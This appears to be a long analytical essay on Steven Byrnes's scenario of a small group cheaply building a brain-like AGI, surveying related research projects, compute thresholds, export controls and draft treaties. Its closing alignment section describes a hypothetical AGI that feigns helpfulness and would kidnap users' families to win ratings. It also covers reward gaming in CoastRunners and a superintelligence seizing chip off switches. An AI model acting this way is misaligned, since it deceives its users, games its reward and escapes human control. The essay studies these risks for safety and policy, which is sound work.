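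Testing would give less warning than it does with LLMs. An LLM's abilities stay roughly the same after a test, but a brain-like system would go on learning. Byrnes warns that it might fail to understand something during a test and figure it out later. Suppose it runs on ten H100s and thinks a hundred times faster than a person. If evaluators find on Monday that it knows little about network security, by Friday it could have had the equivalent of 400 days to study it.

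Evaluators could measure how fast the system learns instead of what it knows. Learning speed is closer to what Byrnes means by general intelligence. They could give the system an unfamiliar subject to study and test it a day later. That would reveal a dangerous learner, but only if the developers gave them access to the system.

Byrnes sees a dilemma for the developers. If they announce how the system works, many others can build one, and takeoff becomes even more sudden. If they keep it secret, nobody outside can evaluate the risk, and few alignment researchers can work on the real system. The dilemma is less strict than he suggests, because the developers could brief a government or a few trusted laboratories without publishing the method. But briefings take time, and in his account there may be only weeks.

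### Who is working on it

The project whose aims match most closely is at Byrnes's own employer, the Astera Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Jed McCaleb, who made a fortune in cryptocurrency. In December 2025 it committed more than $600 million over ten years to a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, who studies how the brain recognises faces and objects (Astera, 2025). Two months later McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, announced over $1 billion in resources for the coming decade. George came from Google DeepMind. His earlier company, Vicarious, became known for programs that learned from very few examples to read the distorted letters in website security checks.

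George's division is studying how an agent can keep learning in a changing environment and how it can tell which of its actions led to a rare reward. According to Astera's *Neuro-AI*, the teams have "significant computational resources" and don't need to raise money, make a profit or publish. They plan to measure their progress on tasks where people still do much better than AI. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that George intends to expand to 30 researchers in 2026, while the neuroscientists record brain activity in mice. So far Astera has announced researchers, funding and research questions, but no algorithm.

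Byrnes hopes efforts to reverse-engineer the cortex will fail until somebody has a better safety plan. He complains that nearly everyone doing the most dangerous research describes it in words that sound like safety, such as "robustness" and "adaptability". He thinks they are sincere but mistaken. McCaleb promises "safe, efficient and aligned AGI" in his announcement. In an earlier published reply to George, Byrnes argued that AGI safety warrants planning ahead.

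George once worked at Numenta, where the Thousand Brains Project also began. Numenta made the project a separate nonprofit in 2025, with Viviane Clay as director and a team of seven. In the project's *2026 and Beyond* (2025), Numenta's co-founder Jeff Hawkins lists continuous learning, low power and minimal training data among its principles. The team is building an open-source system called Monty, which learns about objects by moving its sensors over them. The project's profile on the job site Tech Jobs for Good claims savings in computing power of many orders of magnitude. The Thousand Brains Project's *Q2 Roadmap and Q1 Review* (2026) lists 197 accepted code changes in three months, a working prototype in a physics simulator and better models of objects made of parts. This group is the most like the one Byrnes imagines in its size, its openness and the little attention it gets, but its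 results are still a long way from language or reasoning.

Keen Technologies started with similar ambitions and somewhat more money. Its founder, John Carmack, programmed the games *Doom* and *Quake*. Its first funding round raised $20 million in 2022, according to Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute. Carmack's 2025 slides, *Research Directions*, list six researchers and the motto "Research, not product". In them he rejects LLMs, which he says "can know everything without learning anything".

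One of the six was Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, describes a robot the team built to work an Atari joystick. A camera watches the screen and an ordinary desktop computer runs the learning program. The equipment costs under $1,000 to build and ran for weeks without a mechanical failure. The team found that a program could play much worse when conditions differed even slightly from those it had learned in, and concluded that robots need to keep learning after deployment.

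Sutton and Khurram Javed then left Keen to found Oak Lab. Sutton's design, which Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) summarises, is a model-based reinforcement learner in which every component learns continually and the agent keeps creating its own higher-level concepts. As described, it is closer to Byrnes's algorithm than anything else in this survey, although Sutton arrived at it from reinforcement learning rather than from the anatomy of the cortex. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he called networks' tendency to lose old skills as they learn new ones "totally curable".

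BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes the lab as in its earliest stages. Its algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, and its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts. At one byte each, those parameters would take up 40 times the memory of an RTX 4090, which draws more than 20 times the target power. Reaching the goal would therefore require new hardware as well as a new algorithm, and a small software group could not supply the hardware.

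The richest of the new companies is Ineffable Intelligence in London. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, wants to build a "superlearner" that rediscovers everything, including language and science, from its own experience and without human data. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion and then hired four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues, three of whom had worked on AlphaStar.

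Google Cloud is to supply Ineffable with one of its largest clusters of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Google Cloud, 2026). The British government has also invested in the company through the Sovereign AI fund, which offers access to national supercomputers (Sovereign AI, 2026). Ineffable calls its mission "first contact with superintelligence" and compares the breakthrough it hopes for to Darwin's. Byrnes expects terms like "AGI" and "ASI" to become empty marketing language. If he is right, a small team with a real superintelligence would have trouble making its announcement stand out.

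Other companies are pursuing parts of the same idea. Flourish, which makes brain-inspired models that should use much less power, has raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Sara Hooker's Adaption Labs raised $50 million for models that adapt to each task and need less computing (Fortune, 2026). NeoCognition grew out of Yu Su's work at Ohio State University. Its agents are meant to build a model of the field they work in and learn on the job, according to The Next Web's *NeoCognition raises $40M seed to build AI agents that specialise through experience*.

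The table shows how many training runs six of these projects could each fund if they spent nothing on salaries or other costs. The first figure uses Byrnes's estimate of the price of a run, and the second uses Greenblatt's estimate for an early, inefficient version.

| Project | Money | Runs at $13,000 | Runs at $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen Technologies, first round | $20 million | 1,500 | 0.1 |
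| NeoCognition | $40 million | 3,100 | 0.2 |
| Adaption Labs | $50 million | 3,800 | 0.25 |
| Flourish | $500 million | 38,000 | 2.5 |
| Astera's AGI division, over ten years | $1 billion | 77,000 | 5 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | 85,000 | 5.5 |

If Byrnes is right about cost, all six could afford more full-scale attempts than they could use, and so could many little-known groups. If Greenblatt is right, only the three richest could pay for even one attempt, and they would first have to show investors or donors some progress.

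Most of these projects have few researchers, as in the scenario, but several are as well funded as a large laboratory, and none is secret. The British company register showed Ineffable's incorporation in November 2025, months before Silver publicly raised any money. But the obscure group Byrnes has in mind might be one that no journalist has written about.

### Whether a small group could stay ahead

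The investment boom, which Greenblatt counts as two-to-one evidence against the small-group view, would sway only people who were undecided. Someone who gave a basement takeoff a 10 per cent chance would lower it to about 5 per cent, but someone who started at 90 per cent would still be at 82. Byrnes's view is consistent with the money spent on LLMs, but he has more trouble explaining the money now going to alternatives. He expected a new method to attract little money until it outdid LLMs at something, yet Ineffable raised $1.1 billion within months of its founding. Its investors were probably backing Silver's record rather than an algorithm, so an unknown group with a better idea might still struggle to raise money, and it would face more competition than Byrnes assumed.

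Large laboratories would also benefit if development took few resources. A company that assigned a hundred people to Byrnes's 30 person-years of work could in principle finish in under four months. Research never divides that neatly, but the company would also have more chips and more experienced engineers. The small group would keep its lead only if nobody else understood what it had found, or if the whole rise in capability took a few weeks. Open publication makes the first condition unlikely. Astera promises to share results, data, code and methods as they come, so every large laboratory would learn of a working idea as soon as everyone else.

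Large companies are also looking for such ideas. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), written at Google DeepMind, lists technological paradigm shifts among four pathways from AGI to superintelligence. In Keen Technologies' *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), Carmack recalls that OpenAI's founders tried to recruit him before he started Keen. Lately, researchers have been leaving large companies. George and his research lead Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla left DeepMind for Astera, and Kahn describes a wave of prominent departures from DeepMind. The people most likely to find a new method are therefore spread more widely than before, but many of them have worked together and know roughly what the others are trying, which makes it less likely that one of them will discover something nobody else understands.

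One reader of Byrnes's essay doubted that a project could get far without being noticed. The reader argued that learning requires feedback, and that once an AI has to go beyond what it can read or simulate, it needs real-world experiments, which are slow and hard to hide. Feedback also affects the computing hardware. NVIDIA explains that pretraining runs a fixed set of data through a model, whereas a reinforcement learner has to act, observe, score the result and update itself in tight loops, which puts more strain on memory and on the links between chips.

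Nvidia has an interest in this conclusion because it sells those chips, but Silver chose to spend his investors' money on that basis. His choice is only weak evidence about Byrnes's algorithm, because Silver wants to do without human data, and a program that has to reinvent language needs far more experience than one that can read. Sutton also rejects learning from human data, but he is aiming for a power draw of 20 watts.

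Two cases from 2026 show that very small teams can still produce something new. Dastin reports in *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* that two researchers built a model that handled five trillion pieces of data in a single prompt, about five million times what the flagship models of Anthropic and Google usually take. Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* a program called AlexNot that solves visual puzzles without a neural network. Neither system is brain-like or went from unremarkable to dominant.

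### Signs to look for

Several results would be evidence for the scenario if a small model achieved them with little computing power. The table lists each one with the closest thing that existed by late 2026.

| Sign | Nearest result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| One small, untrained network learns many unfamiliar games as fast as people do | EfficientZero V2 beats a human tester in 15 of 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each | It starts again from nothing for every game |
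| A network learns to converse from a child's 100 million words | Training on grid patterns first lets a transformer learn from text up to 1.6 times faster | LLMs still read at least 150,000 times as much as a child hears |
| A cheap machine learns for months and keeps its old skills | Keen's robot learned for weeks beside a desktop computer | It learned Atari games, with no sign of skills that carry over to other tasks |
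| A simulation of the cortex does useful work | Monty has a prototype in a physics simulator | It has no skills that LLMs lack |
| A tiny program matches large models on a reasoning test | AlexNot scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle | Its designers wrote in the basic concepts by hand |

AlexNot's score shows how easily such results can be misread. Case and Danger compare it with the top three contest scores of 2025 and put its cost at less than a five-thousandth of theirs. But those entries were scored on hidden puzzles, while AlexNot's 13.33 per cent comes from the published set. Combined with the previous year's winning neural network, AlexNot reached 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard. The combined result supports mixing methods at least as much as it supports a single simple core of intelligence.

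Pretrained LLMs have already nearly solved ARC-AGI-3, so a high score alone wouldn't show that someone had built a brain-like learner. An observer would also have to know how much computing power and data went into the system before the test, including any LLM that supplied its training material. A small group that wanted credit for its efficiency would publish those figures, but a group that had become worried about its results might not.

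Rival forecasts imply different signs. If Greenblatt is right, companies will earn money from the new method while it is still worse than the best experts. Ineffable might provide this evidence if its superlearner becomes useful in one field after another and improves mainly as the cluster grows. If LLMs alone are enough, one of them will eventually pass Byrnes's test of building a company.

The signs in the table might also come too late to help much. On Byrnes's estimates, an observer who saw a small network learn to converse from as few words as a child hears would have two years at most to respond, and perhaps only days. So even if many of the pieces in the table are still missing, that is weak evidence that the danger is far off.

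An earlier sign might be that a group stops publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably building a bomb. A group that had always posted its code and suddenly stopped after a promising result would deserve the same attention, although most groups that stop publishing have run out of money or found a customer.

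## What compute governance could still do

A government that noticed one of these signs would need some power to act on it. Most existing and proposed controls on advanced AI are based on how much computing power a developer uses, and the developers in Byrnes's scenario would use very little.

### Why regulators watch chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for governing AI through computing power. Large training runs are easy to detect because they take thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Governments can withhold chips more easily than algorithms or trained models, which are easy to copy. Officials can count chips and work out how much computing they do. Only a few firms can design and make the most advanced chips, so rules for those firms affect nearly every buyer.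 Governments could therefore keep a register of AI chips, have cloud companies report their largest customers, or require several parties to approve a risky training run.

Sastry and colleagues deliberately exclude small-scale computing from their proposals. By their estimate, chips for AI data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips manufactured in 2022, so rules about them would leave ordinary people's computers alone. This exemption protects privacy and reduces safety only slightly, as long as every dangerous system needs an enormous training run. In early 2024 a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost at least $100 million, more than any university laboratory or start-up would spend. But they also warn that compute governance tools can't reliably reach the hardware behind a dangerous model that needs little computing power, and that a determined group could in principle link many gaming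 cards together.

In Byrnes's scenario, about eight gaming cards could finish the training run in a year. He mentions in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that Nvidia had apparently sold 130,000 RTX 4090s by January 2023, mostly to people with gaming PCs. At full speed, those cards alone could do 17,000 such runs a year. If the run is that small and the method is public, it is easy to believe his guess that tens of thousands of actors could train a superintelligence.

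### Training thresholds

The simplest tool is a training threshold, a number of FLOP above which a developer takes on extra legal duties. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its provider has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The idea behind SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. All three states concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

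*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) proposes a draft treaty with much lower thresholds. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The table compares all these thresholds with Byrnes's run, a human lifetime of computation, and Greenblatt's estimate for an early, inefficient version.

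| Line | Byrnes's run (2 × 10²² FLOP) | A lifetime (3 × 10²³ FLOP) | Greenblatt's early version (3 × 10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 10²⁶ | 5,000 times below | 330 times below | 3 times above |
| European Union, 10²⁵ | 500 times below | 33 times below | 30 times above |
| Draft treaty, ban at 10²⁴ | 50 times below | 3 times below | 300 times above |
| Draft treaty, monitoring from 10²² | 2 times above | 30 times above | 30,000 times above |

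The first dangerous system would cross all of these thresholds if Greenblatt is right, but if Byrnes is right, its developers could stay far below the European and Californian ones without trying.

Compute thresholds are becoming less reliable for LLMs too. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that a 10²⁶ threshold had left unregulated the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this could impose costs on smaller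 developers and give richer laboratories an edge, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

A threshold of 10²² operations would cover Byrnes's run, but a run of that size costs about $6,700 in rented chips, so Sacks's objection would then also apply to students and hobbyists. Lawmakers could instead set a low threshold for one kind of system. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a general threshold of 10²⁶ and a lower one of 10²³ for models that learn mainly from biological sequences. Biological sequences are easy to recognise in a training set, but a brain-like learner would be much harder to define in law, because game-playing programs and robots already use many of the same ingredients.

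Lowering the compute threshold would leave another gap, because some duties also depend on market release or revenue. The EU AI Act applies its duties to models that a provider puts on the market and exempts research and development before that point. In California, the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Byrnes expects the developers of a brain-like AGI to have no product and hardly any revenue until they have a superintelligence.

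Some people at the large companies are looking for a better measure than FLOP. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well an LLM predicts text before any further training. Each laboratory would stop at a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to go on. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted, among the drawbacks, that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The loss would therefore indicate very little about a learner that gets nearly all its abilities from reinforcement learning.

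The federal government relies mainly on promises from the largest firms, and these would not cover a small group like the one Byrnes imagines. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed in September 2026 to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they are to hire their auditors by 31 December.

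*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three stricter bills before Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Under the toughest, the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. This suits Byrnes's scenario better than a threshold does, since the evaluators wouldn't have to wait for a release, but it helps only with developers the government already knows about. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, and Byrnes puts the whole takeoff at two years at most. The power to order an emergency halt might be the most useful part, because it would take effect almost immediately.

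### Export controls, registers and inspections

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but some chips still get through. Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026 members of Congress from both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that went to China through a company called Megaspeed, and that Huang claimed not to have known. A leak of a thousand chips hardly matters if the aim is to slow a rival that needs a hundred thousand, but in Byrnes's scenario a thousand H100s would supply a hundred groups.

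Export controls have occasionally covered gaming hardware, including the RTX 4090 from late 2023. Nvidia responded with a slightly slower version for China. But the controls don't restrict groups in the United States, Canada or Britain, where most of the known projects on new learning methods are based.

Registers of large clusters would also miss a small group. The 2023 executive order required companies to report any cluster able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s. A group with ten H100s would have been far below the threshold, with one ten-thousandth of that capacity.

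Scher and colleagues propose a cap on unmonitored hardware. Under their treaty, led by the United States and China, governments would search for existing AI chips using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. This limit is strict for LLMs, because 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the treaty bans training. But the same chips would pass 10²² FLOP in a week and finish Byrnes's training run in two weeks. The developers would be breaking the treaty by training without approval, but inspectors would have no particular reason to visit them.

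The cap would have to be less than one H100, or about eight gaming cards, to stretch Byrnes's run to a full year. Scher and colleagues are not sure that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try. They expect alternatives to deep learning to need far less computing power, and concede that "the agreement would not be robust to their success".

Inspecting the big companies wouldn't necessarily reveal such a run either. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that regulators can set limits on frontier development that outsiders can verify and audit. Dean and Larsen (2026) work out one method in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would log what its chips were doing and publish the totals, so outsiders could check, for example, that research on new capabilities had fallen from 66 to 20 per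 cent of its computing. Dean and Larsen think a company could cheat under the basic version, but that extra auditing would limit the error to about 6 per cent. In a fleet of 550,000 H100s, 6 per cent is 33,000 chips, which could do as much computing in ten minutes as Byrnes's whole training run.

The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, concluded that Anthropic's figures may undermine some plans for a cooperative slowdown. These plans let developers publish their algorithms because governments would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier LLMs need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, unwatched clusters may soon be large enough, if they aren't already. Another user replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so the most powerful ones may well have needed more. Byrnes's algorithm would cause the same problem for these plans immediately, whoever is right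 about LLMs.

Byrnes doubts that controlling training would be enough, even if training takes more computing power than he thinks. He expects the weights of a trained AGI to reach the dark web sooner or later, and retraining a stolen system takes far less computing power than the original run. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who needed one chip and $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2, an LLM whose weights Meta had published. If a large company builds the first brain-like AGI, rules about protecting its weights would matter at least as much as rules about its training run.

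Control over chips might also help after training. A superintelligence that starts on ten H100s needs many more to run a million copies of itself, so a government that could quickly shut down large clusters might limit its growth. Some proposals would build remote off switches into the chips. However, Sastry and colleagues warn that these switches are a security risk, and a superintelligence would presumably be better than any human hacker at disabling or seizing them.

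### Whether the largest developers would stay ahead

The biggest spenders can stay ahead even when training becomes cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy, for instance, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect gives everyone better results for the same money, so the biggest spenders stay ahead and usually discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones. Pilz and colleagues conclude that supervising these spenders helps with the most severe risks, "at least for a time".

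A company that spent $670 million on Byrnes's algorithm would use about 50,000 times as much computing power as a group that spent $13,000, which is 4.7 tenfold increases. At Greenblatt's lower rate of improvement, 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase, the company's system would be 5.6 standard deviations better. That is about the distance Greenblatt puts between a skilled person and a strongly superhuman AI. The company could then use its system for defence, perhaps by finding and fixing security flaws before weaker systems exploited them.

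The advantage of having more chips depends on knowing the algorithm. Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone benefits from each improvement at once. When they relax that assumption, they expect large companies to gain even more, because those companies hire the best researchers and publish less and less. In Byrnes's scenario, a small group knows the algorithm and the large companies don't. If the climb to superintelligence takes weeks, the companies' chips may be useless to them until it is over.

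Byrnes also thinks that even if the method has spread and the large companies have stronger systems, careless people with one or a few AGIs of von Neumann's scientific ability could probably still arrange the manufacture and release of a new pandemic. The companies might fail to coordinate, might not try to protect anyone, or might face an attack that is much easier to carry out than to stop. As a precedent he mentions gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. The world's many clever people and powerful institutions have not banned it.

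Pilz and colleagues accept part of this. They note that even an excellent protein-predicting model may not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one, and they want governments to prepare early for abilities that favour the attacker. Byrnes's precedent, gain-of-function research, is weaker because many scientists defend that research as useful, and a government might act faster against something with fewer defenders. His answer also fits awkwardly with his later essay, *Foom & Doom 1*, where he expects the first superintelligence to overwhelm all competitors. In that case, its motives would matter far more than those of the careless people who came afterwards.

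### Restricting research

If a training run is too small to find, a government could try to stop people from discovering the algorithm. The MIRI draft includes such restrictions, mainly out of concern about steady progress in LLMs. It cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, the amount needed to train a model with GPT-4's abilities would fall from 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the treaty's monitoring threshold in about seven years. A single invention can also cause a sudden drop. The draft uses an estimate that the transformer cut the necessary computing power 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

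The treaty would forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to track through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP used only approved methods. Byrnes's run falls into that range, so a law-abiding group that asked for permission would have to reveal its new algorithm before using it at full scale. Most of the known projects work openly, so the rule might well succeed with them.

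But the drafters would start with research related to current machine learning and extend the ban to other approaches only once those seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Byrnes expects his algorithm to look unimportant until two years or less before superintelligence. A ban broad enough to cover it in time would have to include robotics laboratories and some of the neuroscientists who study the cortex, many of whom hope to treat disease. Byrnes thinks regulation of people who play with toy models and post their papers online is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time, even if it were a good idea.

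*Foom & Doom 1* gives the example, in a footnote, of the American attempt to control encryption. Until the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, and anyone who exported it needed a licence. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Supporters later printed its source code in books, which the rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued for the right to publish his own encryption program, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled that the restrictions violated freedom of speech.

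Byrnes writes that the restrictions failed completely and that the courts struck them down. The first claim is fair, but the legal outcome was less final than he suggests. The court withdrew its ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules in early 2000, before the rehearing. An American law against publishing learning algorithms would face a similar challenge, though its defenders could argue that the danger is far greater.

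The encryption case is also an imperfect test because the knowledge was already public. Academics had been publishing on the subject since the 1970s, and banks and software companies wanted to use it. Nobody has yet published the algorithm in Byrnes's scenario. Governments have had more success controlling nuclear weapons, and the draft treaty appeals to that experience. But a country that learns how a bomb works still has to obtain enriched uranium or plutonium, which is why Sastry and colleagues compare computing power with uranium. In Byrnes's scenario the chips are sold in shops, so a single leak of the algorithm would be enough for others to build AGI.

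### Secrecy by the group in front

Byrnes sees only one way to slow the takeoff deliberately, which is for a group far ahead of the others to keep its work secret and use its lead to test the system in small steps. He doesn't expect people to do this. He thinks a rule requiring AI developers to publish their methods would make the takeoff even more sudden, and he doubts that a government could enforce it on a small group with a few chips.

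A small group can keep a secret more easily than a company with thousands of employees, but secrecy also shuts out evaluators and alignment researchers. In a group of ten people, one worried researcher may be the only source of warning. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but only at developers above its threshold. Legislators could extend this protection to anyone who works on general learning algorithms. They would not need to define a brain-like system precisely or count chips, and the burden on honest researchers would be small.

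### Liability and cooperation

Liability law doesn't depend on chips either. Under the SAFE AI Act, developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Byrnes lists liability among the measures that might help slightly, though he has no strong opinion about it. Sastry and colleagues note that its main weakness is that payment after the fact can't deal with a harm too large for anyone to pay for. A small group could pay for very little. Byrnes also expects hardly anyone to use the system before it becomes superintelligent, so there may be no minor accidents to sue over. Liability might still have some effect earlier, if it led investors and insurers to ask what a research project could turn into.

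He would also like governments to announce that AI companies can work together on safety without breaking antitrust law. In his reply to Pachocki, Kaplan says he is eager to collaborate on shared measures. An agreement among the six White House signatories would matter if one of them, or the LLMs working for them, found the algorithm. It would be more useful against Byrnes's scenario if it also included the small laboratories that work on alternatives to LLMs, because those laboratories have more reason to expect a sudden discovery of their own.

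### The compute overhang

Some people argue that the world would be safer if somebody invented AGI sooner. Their concern is the compute overhang, the stock of chips that could run a new algorithm as soon as someone discovered it. This stock grows every year and spreads to more owners. An algorithm discovered later could therefore spread faster and do more at once, and governments would have more owners to bring into any agreement. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used this reasoning to suggest that shorter timelines would probably bring a slower takeoff.

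Byrnes thinks this argument is very weak if he is right about hardware, because the overhang already exists and inventing the algorithm tomorrow would not avoid it. At his upper bound of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per mind, xAI's 550,000 chips alone could run 5.5 million human-level minds at human speed. More chips would allow more copies, so the argument is still partly right, but going from millions of minds to tens of millions is a much smaller change than going from none to millions. He considers the alignment research that a later date would allow far more valuable than avoiding those extra copies.

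The argument is stronger on Greenblatt's estimate. If the first working version needs 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only owners of large clusters could train it, and their number grows with every year of construction. But the new method could from the start use the data centres that companies have already built for LLMs, so moving quickly could only avoid the data centres they have yet to build.

### Campaigns against language models

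Byrnes also worries that campaigns to pause AI may help the researchers he fears most. The campaigns are mostly about LLMs, so researchers trying to replace LLMs can truthfully say they dislike them too, then present their own approach as the safe alternative. He expects the safety-sounding language these researchers already use to win over colleagues and regulators as well. His fear is reasonable, but he gives no example of a campaign that has endorsed one of their projects.

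Compute thresholds could also encourage developers to look for algorithms that need less computing power. Sastry and colleagues observe that extra scrutiny of large training runs adds a reason to do so, although they note that the commercial reasons are already very strong. A treaty that capped training runs but didn't restrict research would push ambitious researchers towards methods it couldn't detect. Scher and colleagues propose restricting both, which answers this objection in theory.

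Byrnes himself raises a good reply that campaigners could make to him. People have warned about AGI in general terms since Alan Turing did about 75 years ago, but almost nobody listened until the warnings were about chatbots that anyone could try. He responds to this with a sigh and "I dunno".

General warnings may have become easier to make since LLMs got people's attention. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The statement would apply to a brain-like system as much as to an LLM. But a researcher whose toy models can barely steer a robot might sign it without thinking that it applied to her own work.

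## Why alignment would be harder for such a system

If governments can't find or forbid a training run this small, people's safety depends mostly on what the finished system wants. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that a brain-like AGI would not care whether anyone lived or died, including its own programmers, and would act friendly only while that was useful, unless somebody first has a new idea about how to prevent this. He also thinks the LLMs of 2024 were about as nice as they seemed, so he has to explain why a brain-like AGI's different way of learning would make it so much worse.

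### Where the aims come from

An LLM learns to write what people write, and it picks up their habits too. People who write a kind letter are rarely plotting against its recipient, so when an LLM writes kindly, a reader can infer that it probably isn't plotting against her either.

People, by contrast, copy others only when something makes them want to. A person is more likely to take up skateboarding if someone she admires does it than if someone she despises does.

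Byrnes illustrates the point with Ahmed, who is queuing for ice cream. An onlooker learns what Ahmed wants, that he gets it after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. She now knows she could do the same and what would happen, but this doesn't make her want to join the queue unless she already likes ice cream. Most people also react to Ahmed emotionally, perhaps with pity because he looks sad, or scorn because they think only losers buy from that window. Byrnes thinks these reactions come from innate social drives, and that a learner without those drives would see only facts. Understanding other minds wouldn't make it care about them, since hunters and soldiers also work out what their targets are thinking.

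A brain-like AGI would therefore get its aims from its reward function. Suppose its programmers reward it whenever a user rates it highly. It learns that people rate it highly after it helps them, so it helps them, and nobody can tell it apart from a system that cares about them. Later it works out that it could get the same ratings by kidnapping the users' families. Unlike a system that cared about the users, it would reject this plan only if it expected the plan to fail.

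In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes reaches the same conclusion by asking where an AI's abilities come from. If an AI doesn't learn to make effective choices by imitating people, it must search for actions that achieve its goals. Such a search favours whatever works, so he expects the AI to be ruthless unless its programmers know how to prevent that.

Weak systems may show no sign of the problem. Suppose one possible plan in 100,000 harms people and also scores higher than any harmless plan. A system that considers ten plans has a 0.01 per cent chance of finding one, while a system that considers a million will almost certainly find several and choose the one that scores highest. This calculation assumes that nothing in the system's aims counts against hurting people, and most objections to Byrnes are about that assumption.

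### Rewarding the wrong thing

Specification gaming occurs when a learner earns its reward in a way its programmers didn't intend. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a motorboat racing game. The researchers wanted it to win races, but they used the game's points as the reward, and the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way round the course, the program scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

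The targets in CoastRunners were a means to an end, because hitting them normally keeps a player on the course. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) argues that reward functions often mix people's final goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. In a simple example from the paper, even a slight mixture causes severe misalignment.

Worries of this kind became less common after LLMs arrived, because an LLM usually follows the intended meaning of a request rather than its literal wording. Byrnes replies that a programmer would write a brain-like AGI's reward function in code, and that this code would shape the AGI's desires regardless of what the programmer intended. The AGI might understand her intention perfectly, but that understanding would not by itself make the AGI want to do what she intended.

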